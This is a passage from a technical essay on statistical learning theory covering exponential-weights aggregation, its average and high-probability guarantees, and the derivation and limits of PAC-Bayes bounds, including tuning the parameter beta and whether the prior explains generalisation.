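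The average bound for the one-inclusion graph algorithm also uses this leave-one-out identity, and conformal risk control, a method for setting thresholds, relies on the same symmetry. The identity equates two averages, so the proof can give only an average guarantee. The rest of the proof involves no randomness, because it only has to bound the sum for every fixed set of $n+1$ examples.

Let $\ell_{ik}$ be the loss of candidate $k$ on example $i$, let $S_k$ be its total loss on all $n+1$ examples, and let the weights $p_k$ be proportional to $e^{-S_k/T}$. Holding out example $i$ subtracts $\ell_{ik}$ from $S_k$, so the new weights $q_k$ are proportional to $p_k e^{\ell_{ik}/T}$. The mixture that predicts example $i$ therefore gives more weight to the candidates that do badly on it than $p_k$ does.

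The main step is a tilting inequality, which shows that the tilt does limited harm. If $T \ge 4$, then

$$\Big(\sum_k q_k f_k(X_i) - Y_i\Big)^2 \le \sum_k p_k \ell_{ik}.$$

The left side is the loss of the held-out mixture, and the right side is the average loss of a single candidate drawn with the untilted weights. The tilt raises the left side, and averaging the predictions lowers it. Suppose two candidates with equal untilted weights predict 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0. The right side is then 0.5. At $T = 4$ the tilt raises the wrong candidate's weight to 0.56, and the mixture's loss is 0.32. At $T = 0.5$ that weight is 0.88 and the loss is 0.78, so the inequality fails.

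To prove the inequality, write $v_k = |f_k(X_i) - Y_i|$ for the size of each candidate's error, and let $r$ be the root mean square of these errors under the weights $p_k$, so that $r^2$ is the right side. If $r = 0$, both sides are 0. Otherwise, consider the function

$$\phi(v) = \frac{e^{v^2/T}}{v + r}.$$

Its slope has the same sign as $2v(v+r)/T - 1$. Neither $v$ nor $r$ is above 1, so $2v(v+r)$ is at most 4, and for $T \ge 4$ the function never increases. This is where the 4 in the theorem comes from. It follows that $(v^2 - r^2)\phi(v) \le (v^2 - r^2)\phi(r)$, whether $v$ is above or below $r$. The left side of this is $(v - r)e^{v^2/T}$. Averaged over the weights $p_k$, the right side is zero, because $r^2$ is the average of $v^2$. Therefore

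$$\sum_k p_k v_k e^{v_k^2/T} \le r \sum_k p_k e^{v_k^2/T},$$

which means that the average error size under the tilted weights is at most $r$. The mixture's own error is no larger than that average, and squaring completes the argument.

A cruder route would bound the mixture's loss by the tilted average of the candidates' losses, then bound the tilting factor by its largest possible value, $e^{1/T}$. At $T = 4$ this multiplies the risk of the best candidate by 1.28. If that risk is 0.1, the excess risk bound stays at about 0.03 however large the sample is.

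Adding up the tilting inequality over all the examples shows that the total held-out loss is at most $\sum_k p_k S_k$. The last step is a variational inequality for exponential weights:

$$\sum_k p_k S_k \le \min_k S_k + T \ln K.$$

Taking logarithms of the definition of $p_k$ gives $S_k = -T \ln p_k - T \ln Z$, where $Z = \sum_j e^{-S_j/T}$. Averaged over $k$ with weights $p_k$, the first term is $T$ times the entropy of the weights, so it is at most $T \ln K$. The second is at most $\min_k S_k$, because $Z$ is at least as large as its largest term. Dividing by $n+1$ and averaging over samples gives the theorem, since the average of the smallest total is at most the smallest average total.

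Høgsgaard and colleagues report that the idea for the proof, in particular the squared-loss tilting inequality, came from exchanges with ChatGPT 5.5, an OpenAI model.

### Every temperature

The theorem and the negative results together cover almost the whole range of temperatures for squared loss on [0,1]. Here, a mixture fails if, for some distributions and lists of candidates, its excess risk is of a larger order than the best achievable.

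| Temperature $T$ | On average | With high probability |
|---|---|---|
| Below a small constant | Fails | Fails |
| From that constant up to 4 | Not settled | Fails |
| Constant, 4 or more | Optimal | Fails |
| Growing with $n$ | Fails | Fails |

The unsettled range of temperatures is narrow, from 1 to about 1.44. The two-candidate example suggests that the guarantee fails on average at any temperature below 1. The tilting inequality is false below about 1.44, as one can check by putting nearly all the weight on the wrong one of the two candidates that predict 0 and 1, so a proof in the unsettled range would need a different method.

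High temperatures also fail on average on the previous section's problem, where all candidates but one make the same small error. With 100 candidates, 10,000 examples and $T = 100$, the size of that error can be chosen so that the mixture's excess risk is about 0.021 on every sample, which exceeds the 0.015 bound on the average excess risk of picking the best scorer. If $T$ grows with $n$, however slowly, the ratio of the mixture's excess risk to the best achievable can grow without limit.

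The same construction shows that the theorem's upper bound is nearly tight. At $T = 4$ it gives an excess risk of about 0.0008, compared with the upper bound of 0.0018, and the two values converge as $K$ and $n$ grow.

The last column of the table combines two results from the previous section, one for temperatures up to order $\sqrt{n}/\ln n$ and one for higher temperatures. For fixed inputs and normal noise, Dai and colleagues construct a single problem with at least $8\sqrt{n}$ candidates where, for every temperature, the excess risk is at least $1/(4\sqrt{n})$ times the noise variance on at least 6% of samples.

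### What happens on a typical problem

Defenders of average guarantees can reply that a worst case is not a typical one. In Lecué and Mendelson's example, the two candidates differ by $2/\sqrt{n}$, so each sample size has its own bad distribution, whereas a user's distribution stays the same as more data arrive.

Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation*, analyse the case where the best of $K$ candidates has a risk at least $\Delta$ lower than every other. On all but a fraction $K e^{-n\Delta^2/8}$ of samples of $n$ examples, the mixture's excess risk is at most $K e^{-n\Delta/(2T)}$. With 100 candidates, 10,000 examples, $T = 4$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, the fraction is 0.0004 and the excess risk on the other samples is practically zero. The progressive mixture does not improve this quickly on a fixed problem.

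The result is less useful when candidates are close together. At $\Delta = 0.05$ the fraction is above 1 with 10,000 examples, and it falls to 5% only at about 24,000. Neighbouring settings on a grid often differ by much less than 0.05. Confusing nearly tied candidates adds little excess risk in absolute terms, since the excess risk of a mixture is at most the weighted average of its candidates' excess risks. The added risk can still be many times larger than $\ln K/n$.

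An average guarantee also suits someone who uses the procedure on many problems. If a company fits a separate mixture of 100 candidates in each of a thousand markets, with 10,000 examples in each, the theorem bounds the expected excess risk per market by 0.0018, even if every market has a different distribution.

### Weaker assumptions about the data

Linear regression is a second example. The task is to predict an outcome from $d$ input variables about as well as the best linear function does. Standard guarantees for least squares assume that the inputs are well-behaved, for instance that extreme values are not too influential. Mourtada, Vaškevičius and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Distribution-Free Robust Linear Regression*, assume nothing about the inputs and require only that the average squared outcome at any given input is at most $m^2$. They fit ordinary least squares to $n$ examples,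 clip the predictions to $[-m, m]$, and use a leave-one-out argument to prove that the average excess risk is at most $8m^2 d/(n+1)$. With ten variables, 10,000 examples and $m = 1$, the bound is about 0.008.

No method that always returns a linear function can have such a guarantee without some information about the inputs. The cut-off makes the predictor non-linear, so its excess risk can be negative.

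As with exponential weights, the average hides failures on some samples. In one of Mourtada and colleagues' examples, the input and the outcome are both 1 except with probability $1/n$, when the input is $\sqrt{n}$ and the outcome is 0. The best line through the origin has a risk of about 0.5, because no single slope fits both cases. The excess risk depends on how many times the rare case appears in the sample. It appears four or more times in about 2% of samples, and the excess risk is then at least 0.1, however large $n$ is.

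However, the cut-off method beats the best line on the 92% of samples with at most two rare examples, often by a wide margin. For large $n$, its average excess risk in this example is about $-0.28$. Whether the method counts as a failure depends on whether the user cares about the 2% or about its general performance.

High-probability guarantees are possible under such weak assumptions too. Mourtada and colleagues also construct an estimator whose excess risk is of order $m^2(d \ln(n/d) + \ln(1/\delta))/n$ with probability $1 - \delta$, with no condition on the inputs. The procedure is much more complicated, and the user has to choose $\delta$ before running it. The average guarantee has the advantage of covering a simple method that people already use.

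### What the failures concede

The average bound does not hold with high probability at any temperature, which counts in favour of the opposing view. The figure of 0.0018 doesn't limit the excess risk of one user's mixture at any stated confidence level. In Lecué and Mendelson's two-candidate example, with 10,000 examples and $T = 4$, the average bound is 0.0003, yet the excess risk is above 0.01 on about 1.4% of samples.

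A user who changes the procedure for this reason can keep the average guarantee. Q-aggregation chooses its weights using the empirical risk of the mixture as well as those of the candidates, so it accounts for the gain from averaging. Dai and colleagues introduced Q-aggregation for fixed inputs. Lecué and Rigollet (2013) proved in *Optimal Learning with Q-Aggregation* that it is optimal both on average and with high probability when the inputs are random, for a class of losses that includes bounded squared loss.

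The Q-aggregation paper by Høgsgaard and colleagues also weakens the argument from typical problems. On a fixed problem with finitely many candidates, Q-aggregation has an excess risk of zero or less on all but an exponentially small fraction of samples, while exponential weights always leave some weight on the worse candidates. A good average is therefore not a reason to prefer exponential weights for a new system. The 2026 theorem matters more to people who already use exponential weights at a constant temperature, because it explains good average results that the standard PAC-Bayes bound could not.

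## The PAC-Bayes explanation of why tuned parameters do well

The theorem about exponential weights covers one procedure and one kind of loss. PAC-Bayes bounds cover any way of choosing from any set of candidates, including a continuous range of values, provided that the user fixes a prior before seeing the data. Supporters of these bounds argue that tuned parameters do well because a typical choice stays close to the prior.

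David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds in 1998 and 1999. The version below, which Alquier teaches first, comes from Olivier Catoni. His monograph *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007) develops it much further.

### Deriving the basic bound

Before seeing the sample, the user fixes a prior $\pi$ over the candidates and a positive number $\beta$. After seeing it, the user may choose any posterior $\rho$. Let $R(\rho)$ and $r(\rho)$ be the average risk and the average empirical risk of a candidate drawn from $\rho$, for a loss between 0 and 1. On a list of candidates, the KL divergence is

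$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi) = \sum_w \rho(w) \ln\frac{\rho(w)}{\pi(w)}.$$

It is 0 if $\rho$ equals $\pi$. If $\pi$ is flat over $K$ candidates and $\rho$ puts all its weight on one of them, it is $\ln K$. The basic bound is that, for all but a fraction $\delta$ of samples, every posterior satisfies

$$R(\rho) \le r(\rho) + \frac{\beta}{8n} + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\beta}.$$

The proof starts with a single candidate $w$ that does not depend on the sample. The exponential form of Hoeffding's inequality, which also gave the average bound for a thousand settings, is

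$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[e^{\beta(R(w) - r(w))}\big] \le e^{\beta^2/8n}.$$

Next, average both sides over candidates drawn from the prior. Because the prior does not depend on the sample, one can average over candidates first and over samples second, so

$$\mathbb{E}_S[M_S] \le 1, \qquad M_S = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim\pi}\big[e^{\beta(R(w) - r(w)) - \beta^2/8n}\big].$$

$M_S$ is one number for each sample. It is large if many of the candidates that the prior favours look better on the sample than they are.

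The next step, called the change of measure, moves from the prior to the posterior. For any function $h$ of the candidates and any $\rho$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\rho}[h(w)] \le \mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{w\sim\pi}\big[e^{h(w)}\big].$$

To see why, let $\pi_h$ be the prior reweighted in proportion to $e^{h(w)}$. Writing out the definitions gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi_h) = \mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{w\sim\rho}[h(w)] + \ln \mathbb{E}_{w\sim\pi}\big[e^{h(w)}\big],$$

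and a KL divergence is never negative. Taking $h$ to be the exponent in $M_S$ gives, on every sample and for every posterior,

$$\beta\big(R(\rho) - r(\rho)\big) - \frac{\beta^2}{8n} - \mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi) \le \ln M_S.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $\rho$, which is why the user can choose $\rho$ after seeing the data.

Finally, by Markov's inequality, $M_S$ exceeds $1/\delta$ on at most a fraction $\delta$ of samples. On the rest, $\ln M_S$ is at most $\ln(1/\delta)$, and rearranging gives the bound. Because we apply Markov's inequality to an exponential, it adds only $\ln(1/\delta)/\beta$ to the bound instead of multiplying it by the usual $1/\delta$.

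In *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020) point out that the last two steps need no assumptions about the loss or the data. The bounded loss, the independent examples and the fixed prior are needed only to control the average of the exponential. Replacing $\beta(R - r)$ with another measure of the gap and working out the average of its exponential therefore gives a new bound.

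### The Gibbs posterior

For a given $\beta$, the best posterior is the one that minimises $r(\rho) + \mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)/\beta$. Putting $h = -\beta r$ into the identity for the KL divergence gives

$$r(\rho) + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)}{\beta} = \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi_\beta)}{\beta} - \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}_{w\sim\pi}\big[e^{-\beta r(w)}\big],$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the prior reweighted in proportion to $e^{-\beta r(w)}$. Only the first term on the right depends on $\rho$, and it is 0 when $\rho = \pi_\beta$. So the minimiser is $\pi_\beta$, the Gibbs posterior. With a flat prior over a list, it is the weighting that exponential weights use at temperature $T = n/\beta$.

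The user doesn't have to choose this posterior, or use the prior for anything except the bound. They can tune a parameter by trial and error, put a narrow distribution around the chosen value, and apply the bound to that distribution.

### One inequality, three guarantees

The fact that $M_S$ is at most 1 on average yields more than the in-probability bound. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so the average of $\ln M_S$ is at most 0. If $\rho_S$ is the posterior that a procedure chooses on the sample $S$, then

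$$\mathbb{E}_S[R(\rho_S)] \le \mathbb{E}_S\left[r(\rho_S) + \frac{\beta}{8n} + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho_S\|\pi)}{\beta}\right].$$

This is the in-expectation bound.

Its size depends on the prior, and Catoni identifies the best one. Let $\bar\rho$ be the average of the posteriors $\rho_S$ over all the samples that could have been drawn. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_S[\mathrm{KL}(\rho_S\|\pi)] = \mathbb{E}_S[\mathrm{KL}(\rho_S\|\bar\rho)] + \mathrm{KL}(\bar\rho\|\pi),$$

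so the average KL divergence is smallest when $\pi = \bar\rho$. What remains is the mutual information $I$ between the sample and the chosen candidate, which measures how much the sample determines the choice. With the best $\beta$, the average gap is at most $\sqrt{I/2n}$. Information theorists also study bounds of this form. As Hellström and colleagues recount, they treat a learning algorithm as a communication channel from the data to the predictor.

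Suppose a procedure tunes over a grid of 1,000 settings but only ever returns one of the same ten, each equally often. With a flat prior over the grid, the KL divergence is $\ln 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$ on every sample. The mutual information is only $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. The other 4.6 comes from the flat prior, which spreads its weight over all 1,000 settings rather than just those ten. With 10,000 examples, using the mutual information instead of the KL divergence lowers the bound on the average gap from 0.019 to 0.011. The user can't normally compute the smaller bound, because $\bar\rho$ depends on the unknown source of the data, but it still holds and can help to explain why the gap is small.

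The remaining guarantee concerns a single candidate drawn from the posterior. Return to the average over candidates in $M_S$, and draw them from $\rho_S$ instead of $\pi$. To correct for the change, divide by the ratio $\rho_S(w)/\pi(w)$. The average over samples and draws is still at most 1, so Markov's inequality gives, for all but a fraction $\delta$ of the joint draws of sample and candidate,

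$$R(w) \le r(w) + \frac{\beta}{8n} + \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{\rho_S(w)}{\pi(w)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

The logarithm of the ratio replaces the KL divergence, which is its average over draws. For the Gibbs posterior this logarithm is $-\beta r(w) - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e^{-\beta r}]$, so the $r(w)$ terms cancel and the bound is the same for every candidate drawn. Catoni notes that, in the in-probability version, this number also bounds the average risk of the Gibbs posterior. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) therefore combines the two versions in one theorem.

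The single-draw bound covers only one way of choosing the candidate. If someone draws candidates from several posteriors and keeps the one with the smallest bound, that bound may fail with probability greater than $\delta$.

### A notation for both kinds of guarantee

Grünwald, Pérez-Ortiz and Mhammedi (2023), in *Exponential Stochastic Inequality*, develop a notation for what these proofs have in common. For random quantities $X$ and $Y$, the statement $X \trianglelefteq_\eta Y$ means that $\mathbb{E}[e^{\eta(X - Y)}] \le 1$. Jensen's inequality then gives $\mathbb{E}[X] \le \mathbb{E}[Y]$, and Markov's inequality gives $X \le Y + \ln(1/\delta)/\eta$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. In this notation, the basic bound is

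$$R(\rho_S) - r(\rho_S) - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho_S\|\pi)}{\beta} \;\trianglelefteq_\beta\; \frac{\beta}{8n}.$$

One can chain two of these inequalities, as with ordinary ones, if one halves $\eta$.

The average bound for exponential weights at a constant temperature cannot be strengthened to an inequality in this notation with $\eta$ of order $n$ and a right-hand side of order $1/n$. Such an inequality would make the excess risk of order $1/n$ with high probability as well as on average, and Lecué and Mendelson's counterexample rules that out.

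PAC-Bayes bounds that hold on average are called MAC-Bayes bounds, for "mean approximately correct". *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2021) derives them from PAC-Bayes bounds, then obtains mutual-information bounds by choosing a special prior. Its main addition is a prior that may depend on the training sample mixed with a second, imaginary "ghost" sample.

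Suppose a learner always places a cut-off at one of its $n$ training points on the number line. A posterior that puts all its weight on one point has an infinite KL divergence from any continuous prior, so the basic bound is useless. The proof can instead shuffle the training sample together with a ghost sample of $n$ points. A prior that is flat over all $2n$ points doesn't depend on which of them the learner trained on, so the proof can still use the randomness of that split. The KL divergence is then at most $\ln 2n$, which is 9.9 for 10,000 examples. The same idea gives useful bounds for every class with a finite VC dimension.

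Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou also obtain faster rates under extra conditions on the loss. For losses such as bounded squared loss, the penalty can be of order $\mathrm{KL}/n$ instead of $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/n}$. With a KL divergence of 5 and 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, the two penalties are 0.0005 and 0.022.

### Why tuning can cost so little

Unequal prior weights can make the KL divergence smaller than the union bound's $\ln K$. Suppose a user with 1,000 settings gives half of the prior weight to the ten settings nearest the default and spreads the rest evenly over the other 990. The KL divergence is $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ if the user picks one of the ten, and $\ln 1{,}980 \approx 7.6$ otherwise. With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, Hoeffding's inequality, with the failure probability shared out in proportion to the prior weights, gives a penalty of 0.017 near the default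 and 0.023 elsewhere, compared with 0.022 everywhere under a flat prior. The unequal prior therefore lowers the penalty by about 0.005 if the user picks a setting near the default, and raises it by only about 0.001 otherwise.

A flat prior can also give a cheap choice if many settings do well. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the prior weight lies on settings with an empirical risk of at most $r_0$. Then $\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^{-\beta r}]$ is at least $p\,e^{-\beta r_0}$, and the in-probability bound for the Gibbs posterior becomes

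$$R(\pi_\beta) \le r_0 + \frac{\beta}{8n} + \frac{\ln(1/p) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\beta}.$$

The formula depends on the fraction $p$ of settings that do well, not on the total number of settings. If one setting in 148 does well, $\ln(1/p)$ is 5, whether the grid has a thousand values or a million. The union bound's penalty grows with the grid, from 0.022 for a thousand values to 0.029 for a million.

The size of the move away from the prior depends on how much there is to gain. Because the Gibbs posterior minimises $r(\rho) + \mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)/\beta$, it does at least as well on this measure as the prior itself, which means that

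$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\|\pi) \le \beta\,\big(r(\pi) - r(\pi_\beta)\big).$$

At $\beta = 800$, if tuning lowers the average empirical risk by half a percentage point, the KL divergence is at most 4. Tuning a parameter that hardly affects the results therefore produces only a small KL divergence when $\beta$ is moderate.

For a continuous parameter, the cost has two parts. Suppose a user tunes the logarithm of a step size, with a normal prior of standard deviation 1 centred on the default. The posterior is a normal distribution around the tuned value, which is a distance $m$ from the default, with standard deviation $s$. The formula that Alquier gives for normal distributions then becomes

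$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{m^2}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(s^2 - 1 + 2\ln\frac{1}{s}\right).$$

The first term grows with distance from the default and the second with precision. With $s = 0.1$, the KL divergence is 1.8 at the default, 2.3 at one prior standard deviation from it and 6.3 at three. Each further decimal place of precision adds about $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, so the divergence would be infinite if the value were specified exactly. Very high precision is seldom necessary, because if the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit change in the parameter, the risk of the tuned value differs from that of the posterior by at most $Ls$.

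With many parameters the same principle can matter much more. Alquier uses a network with about a million weights, each +1 or −1, to show how counting candidates fails. With a flat prior and 10,000 examples, a posterior that specifies all the weights has a KL divergence of 693,000 nats from the prior. The resulting penalty is about 5.9, which is useless because an error rate is at most 1. A posterior that fixes only 100 of the weights and leaves the rest random has a divergence of $100 \ln 2 \approx 69$ nats. If the user chose $\beta$ in advance for a divergence of this size, the penalty is 0.06. This calculation doesn't show whether a network with so many random weights would fit the data.

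This explanation of why tuning does little harm to generalisation applies only to the extent that the prior puts weight where the tuned value ends up. It also concerns a distribution of values, so applying it to the single value the user keeps requires a further argument, such as the one about $L$.

### Tuning β itself

The number $\beta$ is a constant in the bound and may also set the temperature of the posterior, but the two values need not be the same. The basic bound holds for all posteriors at once, including the Gibbs posterior at every temperature, so a user may tune the temperature on the data without any correction. For example, with $\beta = 800$ in the bound, 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, a user might prefer a colder posterior whose KL divergence is 9. The bound still holds, with a penalty of $0.010 + 12.0/800 = 0.025$.

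The guarantee does not cover choosing the constant $\beta$ after seeing the sample. For each $\beta$ the bound fails on at most a fraction $\delta$ of samples, but different values of $\beta$ can fail on different samples. Someone who picks the best $\beta$ for each sample may run into all of these failures, which is the same selection problem the bound was meant to solve.

Take a KL divergence of 5. The penalty is

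$$\frac{\beta}{80{,}000} + \frac{5 + 2.996}{\beta},$$

and it is smallest at $\beta = \sqrt{80{,}000 \times 7.996} \approx 800$, where both terms are 0.010 and the total is 0.020. The optimum is fairly flat, since a $\beta$ of 400 or 1,600 gives 0.025. But a $\beta$ of 100 gives 0.081, and the user can't know the KL divergence before seeing the data.

*More PAC-Bayes bounds* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) lists two published papers that mistakenly put the best $\beta$ for the observed data into a bound that was valid only for a $\beta$ chosen beforehand. One of the two proofs was later repaired.

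The usual remedy is to fix a grid of values for $\beta$ in advance and split $\delta$ among them. With 20 values, $\ln(1/\delta)$ becomes $\ln(20/\delta)$, which adds 3.0 to the KL divergence and raises the penalty from 0.020 to 0.023. Seldin uses such a grid for a bound that also depends on the average squared loss. *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains* (2025) contains the same correction for dependent examples.

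The spacing of the grid matters more than its length. If 20 values are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale between 1 and 10,000, one of them is always within a factor of 1.3 of the best value, which adds at most 3% to the penalty. A grid of every whole number from 1 to 10,000 adds 9.2 to the KL divergence. Catoni avoids an upper limit by using every power $\alpha^k$ of a number $\alpha$ greater than 1, and gives $\alpha^k$ a share $1/((k+1)(k+2))$ of the failure probability. These shares add up to 1.

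Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues divide up the samples instead of the values of $\beta$. They group the samples by the KL divergence, rounded up to a whole number. The best $\beta$ is almost the same for every sample in a group, so they fix one value per group in advance, and a union bound over the groups completes the proof. The method works even if there is no formula for the best $\beta$, so it is useful for unbounded losses.

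| How the user chooses $\beta$ | Added to the KL divergence of 5 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| In advance, and by luck the best value | 0 | 0.020 |
| From 20 logarithmically spaced values | 3.0 | 0.023 |
| From all powers of 2 | 4.9 | 0.025 |
| By grouping samples, with no limit on the KL divergence | 5.1 | 0.026 |
| From every whole number up to 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.029 |

### Bounds that hold for every β at once

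A different kind of proof leaves $\beta$ out until the end. Let $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)$ be the KL divergence between two biased coins that come up heads with probabilities $q$ and $p$. A bound by John Langford and Matthias Seeger, which Andreas Maurer later sharpened, is that for all but a fraction $\delta$ of samples, every posterior satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(r(\rho)\,\|\,R(\rho)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi) + \ln(\xi(n)/\delta)}{n},$$

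where $\xi(n)$ is at most $2 + \sqrt{2n}$. There is no $\beta$ to choose. However, one can write the left side as the largest value of a certain expression in $\beta$. If the largest value is below the limit, so is every other value, and Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues conclude that for every $\beta > 0$ at once

$$R(\rho) \le \frac{1 - \exp\left(-\dfrac{\beta\, r(\rho)}{n} - \dfrac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi) + \ln(\xi(n)/\delta)}{n}\right)}{1 - e^{-\beta/n}}.$$

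Catoni had proved this formula, without the $\xi(n)$, for a single $\beta$ fixed in advance. Allowing every $\beta$ adds $\ln \xi(n)$ to the KL divergence, a term that is at most 5.0 for 10,000 examples.

In return, the penalty is smaller when the empirical risk is low, because the number of mistakes varies less from sample to sample if mistakes are rare. With a KL divergence of 5, the penalty is 0.025 if the posterior makes mistakes on half of the sample and 0.012 if it makes mistakes on 5%, compared with 0.020 for the basic bound. The best $\beta$ in the 5% case is about 2,300, so a good fit justifies a lower temperature.

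*How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma et al., 2021) examines how much of this penalty comes from not knowing the best $\beta$. The paper calls it "illegal" to choose $\beta$ on the data without a correction, but shows that, on any given dataset, no bound from the general family that includes Catoni's and Langford and Seeger's can be smaller than Catoni's formula with the best $\beta$. In the example with 5% errors, that limit is a penalty of 0.009, and the legal bound of 0.012 is 0.003 above it. Nobody has shown that the limit is itself a valid bound.

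Minimising such a bound over both the posterior and $\beta$ gives a Gibbs posterior whose temperature depends on the data. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues suggest updating the posterior and $\beta$ in turn, although this may not find the best pair. *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification* (2026) gives an exact solution for a related learning rule, a Gibbs posterior whose $\beta$ is a function of the posterior's own empirical risk $q$. In the version that matches a Bayesian who estimates the noise level from the same data, $\beta = n \ln((1-q)/q)$. With 10,000 examples and 5% errors, $\beta$ is about 29,000, which is a temperature ($n/\beta$) of 0.34, low enough to make overfitting a serious possibility.

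Researchers have begun to apply bounds that hold for every $\beta$. *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning* (2026) concerns rules for deciding who should get which treatment. Its bound holds for all posteriors and all values of the scale parameter, so the user can select a temperature on the data and still have a guarantee for the resulting rule.

The in-expectation bound avoids the problem in another way. The best $\beta$ depends on the average KL divergence over all samples, which is a fixed number, so no correction is needed. If that average is 5, the best $\beta$ is about 630 and the penalty is 0.016. But in practice we see the KL divergence of only one sample. Catoni discusses choosing $\beta$ and comparing models by computing the quantity inside the average bound on that sample. This quantity has better constants than the in-probability bound, and people often shrink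 the constants in theorems anyway. But one quantity can be larger than another on average and smaller on most samples, so Catoni considers this way of tuning "a hazardous business".

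## The case against PAC-Bayes as an explanation

On the PAC-Bayes account, a tuned value generalises because it lies where the prior already put enough weight. This doesn't explain why a prior fixed before the data should have put weight there. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Good is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?* that for most PAC-Bayes bounds, only this prior weight matters. The paper disputes what people take the theorems to explain, not the theorems themselves.

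### What the best guarantee depends on

The argument covers every bound that depends on the posterior $\rho$ through only two numbers. One is its average empirical risk $r(\rho)$. The other is a divergence from the prior of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\pi}\left[D\!\left(\frac{\rho(w)}{\pi(w)}\right)\right],$$

where $D$ is a convex function and a larger divergence never makes the bound smaller. Taking $D(x) = x\ln x$ gives the KL divergence, so the basic bound qualifies, and so does Langford and Seeger's. For any such bound and any sample, the smallest value that any posterior can achieve depends only on how the empirical risk $r(w)$ is distributed when one draws $w$ from the prior.

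The proof groups the candidates by their empirical risk. Given any posterior, we can keep the total weight it gives each group and redistribute that weight within the group in proportion to the prior. This leaves the average empirical risk unchanged, because all candidates in a group have the same risk, and by Jensen's inequality it cannot increase the KL divergence from the prior. For example, if four candidates have equal prior weight and two of them make no mistakes on the sample, a posterior that puts all its weight on one of these two has a KL divergence of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, while one that splits its weight equally between them has $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and the same empirical risk. Finding the best posterior therefore only requires choosing how much weight to give each level of risk.

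A PAC-Bayes bound has the same form whether the candidates are cut-offs on a line or networks with a million weights, and it does not depend directly on whether the labels mean anything. With coin flips as labels, a valid bound must be large on most samples. The bound can be small for the real labels only if the prior gives more weight to candidates that fit the real labels than to candidates that fit random ones.

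A prior can do this without being good on average. Picard-Weibel and colleagues take $n = 500$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\beta = 100$, with two predictors, one that makes no mistakes on the sample and one that is wrong half the time. Under a flat prior the average empirical risk is 0.25. The Gibbs posterior moves almost all its weight to the perfect predictor, and the basic bound is

$$0 + \frac{100}{8 \times 500} + \frac{\ln 2 + \ln 20}{100} \approx 0.062.$$

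A prior that puts all its weight on a single predictor with a 10% error rate has a much lower average risk, but the posterior must then equal the prior, so the bound is $0.1 + 0.025 + 0.030 = 0.155$. The bound depends on how much weight the prior puts near the lowest risk, not on its average risk, and even a small weight there helps a lot. The perfect predictor's prior weight could fall to one in 22,000, with useless predictors sharing the rest, before the bound rose to 0.155.

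### How much weight the prior needs

Suppose a share $p$ of the prior lies on predictors that make no mistakes on the sample and the rest lies on useless ones. With the best $\beta$, the Gibbs posterior's bound from the previous section is then $\sqrt{(\ln(1/p) + \ln(1/\delta))/2n}$, and to bring it down to a target $G$ the prior needs

$$p \ge \frac{e^{-2nG^2}}{\delta}.$$

Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove a version that allows imperfect predictors. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the prior must put at least $\alpha e^{-2nG^2}/\delta$ of its weight on predictors with empirical risk at most $G/(1-\alpha)$. If $G$ is below $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$, no prior can meet this requirement.

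Their example is MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. To guarantee an error rate of at most 1.5% with $\delta = 0.035$, the prior must put about $5 \times 10^{-12}$ of its weight on predictors with error rates of at most about 1.7%. A numerical calculation gives a stricter condition, that the prior must put $5.3 \times 10^{-11}$ of its weight on predictors with error rates below 1%.

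These numbers are tiny, but a prior chosen without data may not meet them. A predictor that guesses every digit at random has a chance below $10^{-50{,}000}$ of getting so few wrong. If the prior already sorts the images perfectly into the ten digits and only has to guess which group is which digit, the chance of guessing right is $1/10! \approx 2.8 \times 10^{-7}$, which is enough. If it sorts them into twenty groups, two per digit, and labels each group at random, the chance falls to $10^{-20}$, which is too small.

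The threshold looks more forbidding than it is, however, because the bound depends on the logarithm of $p$. With the twenty-group prior, the basic bound still gives a guarantee of 2.0%. And much of the difficulty comes from using the basic bound on a problem with so few errors. At an empirical risk of 0, Langford and Seeger's bound becomes

$$R(\rho) \le 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{\ln(1/p) + \ln(\xi(n)/\delta)}{n}\right),$$

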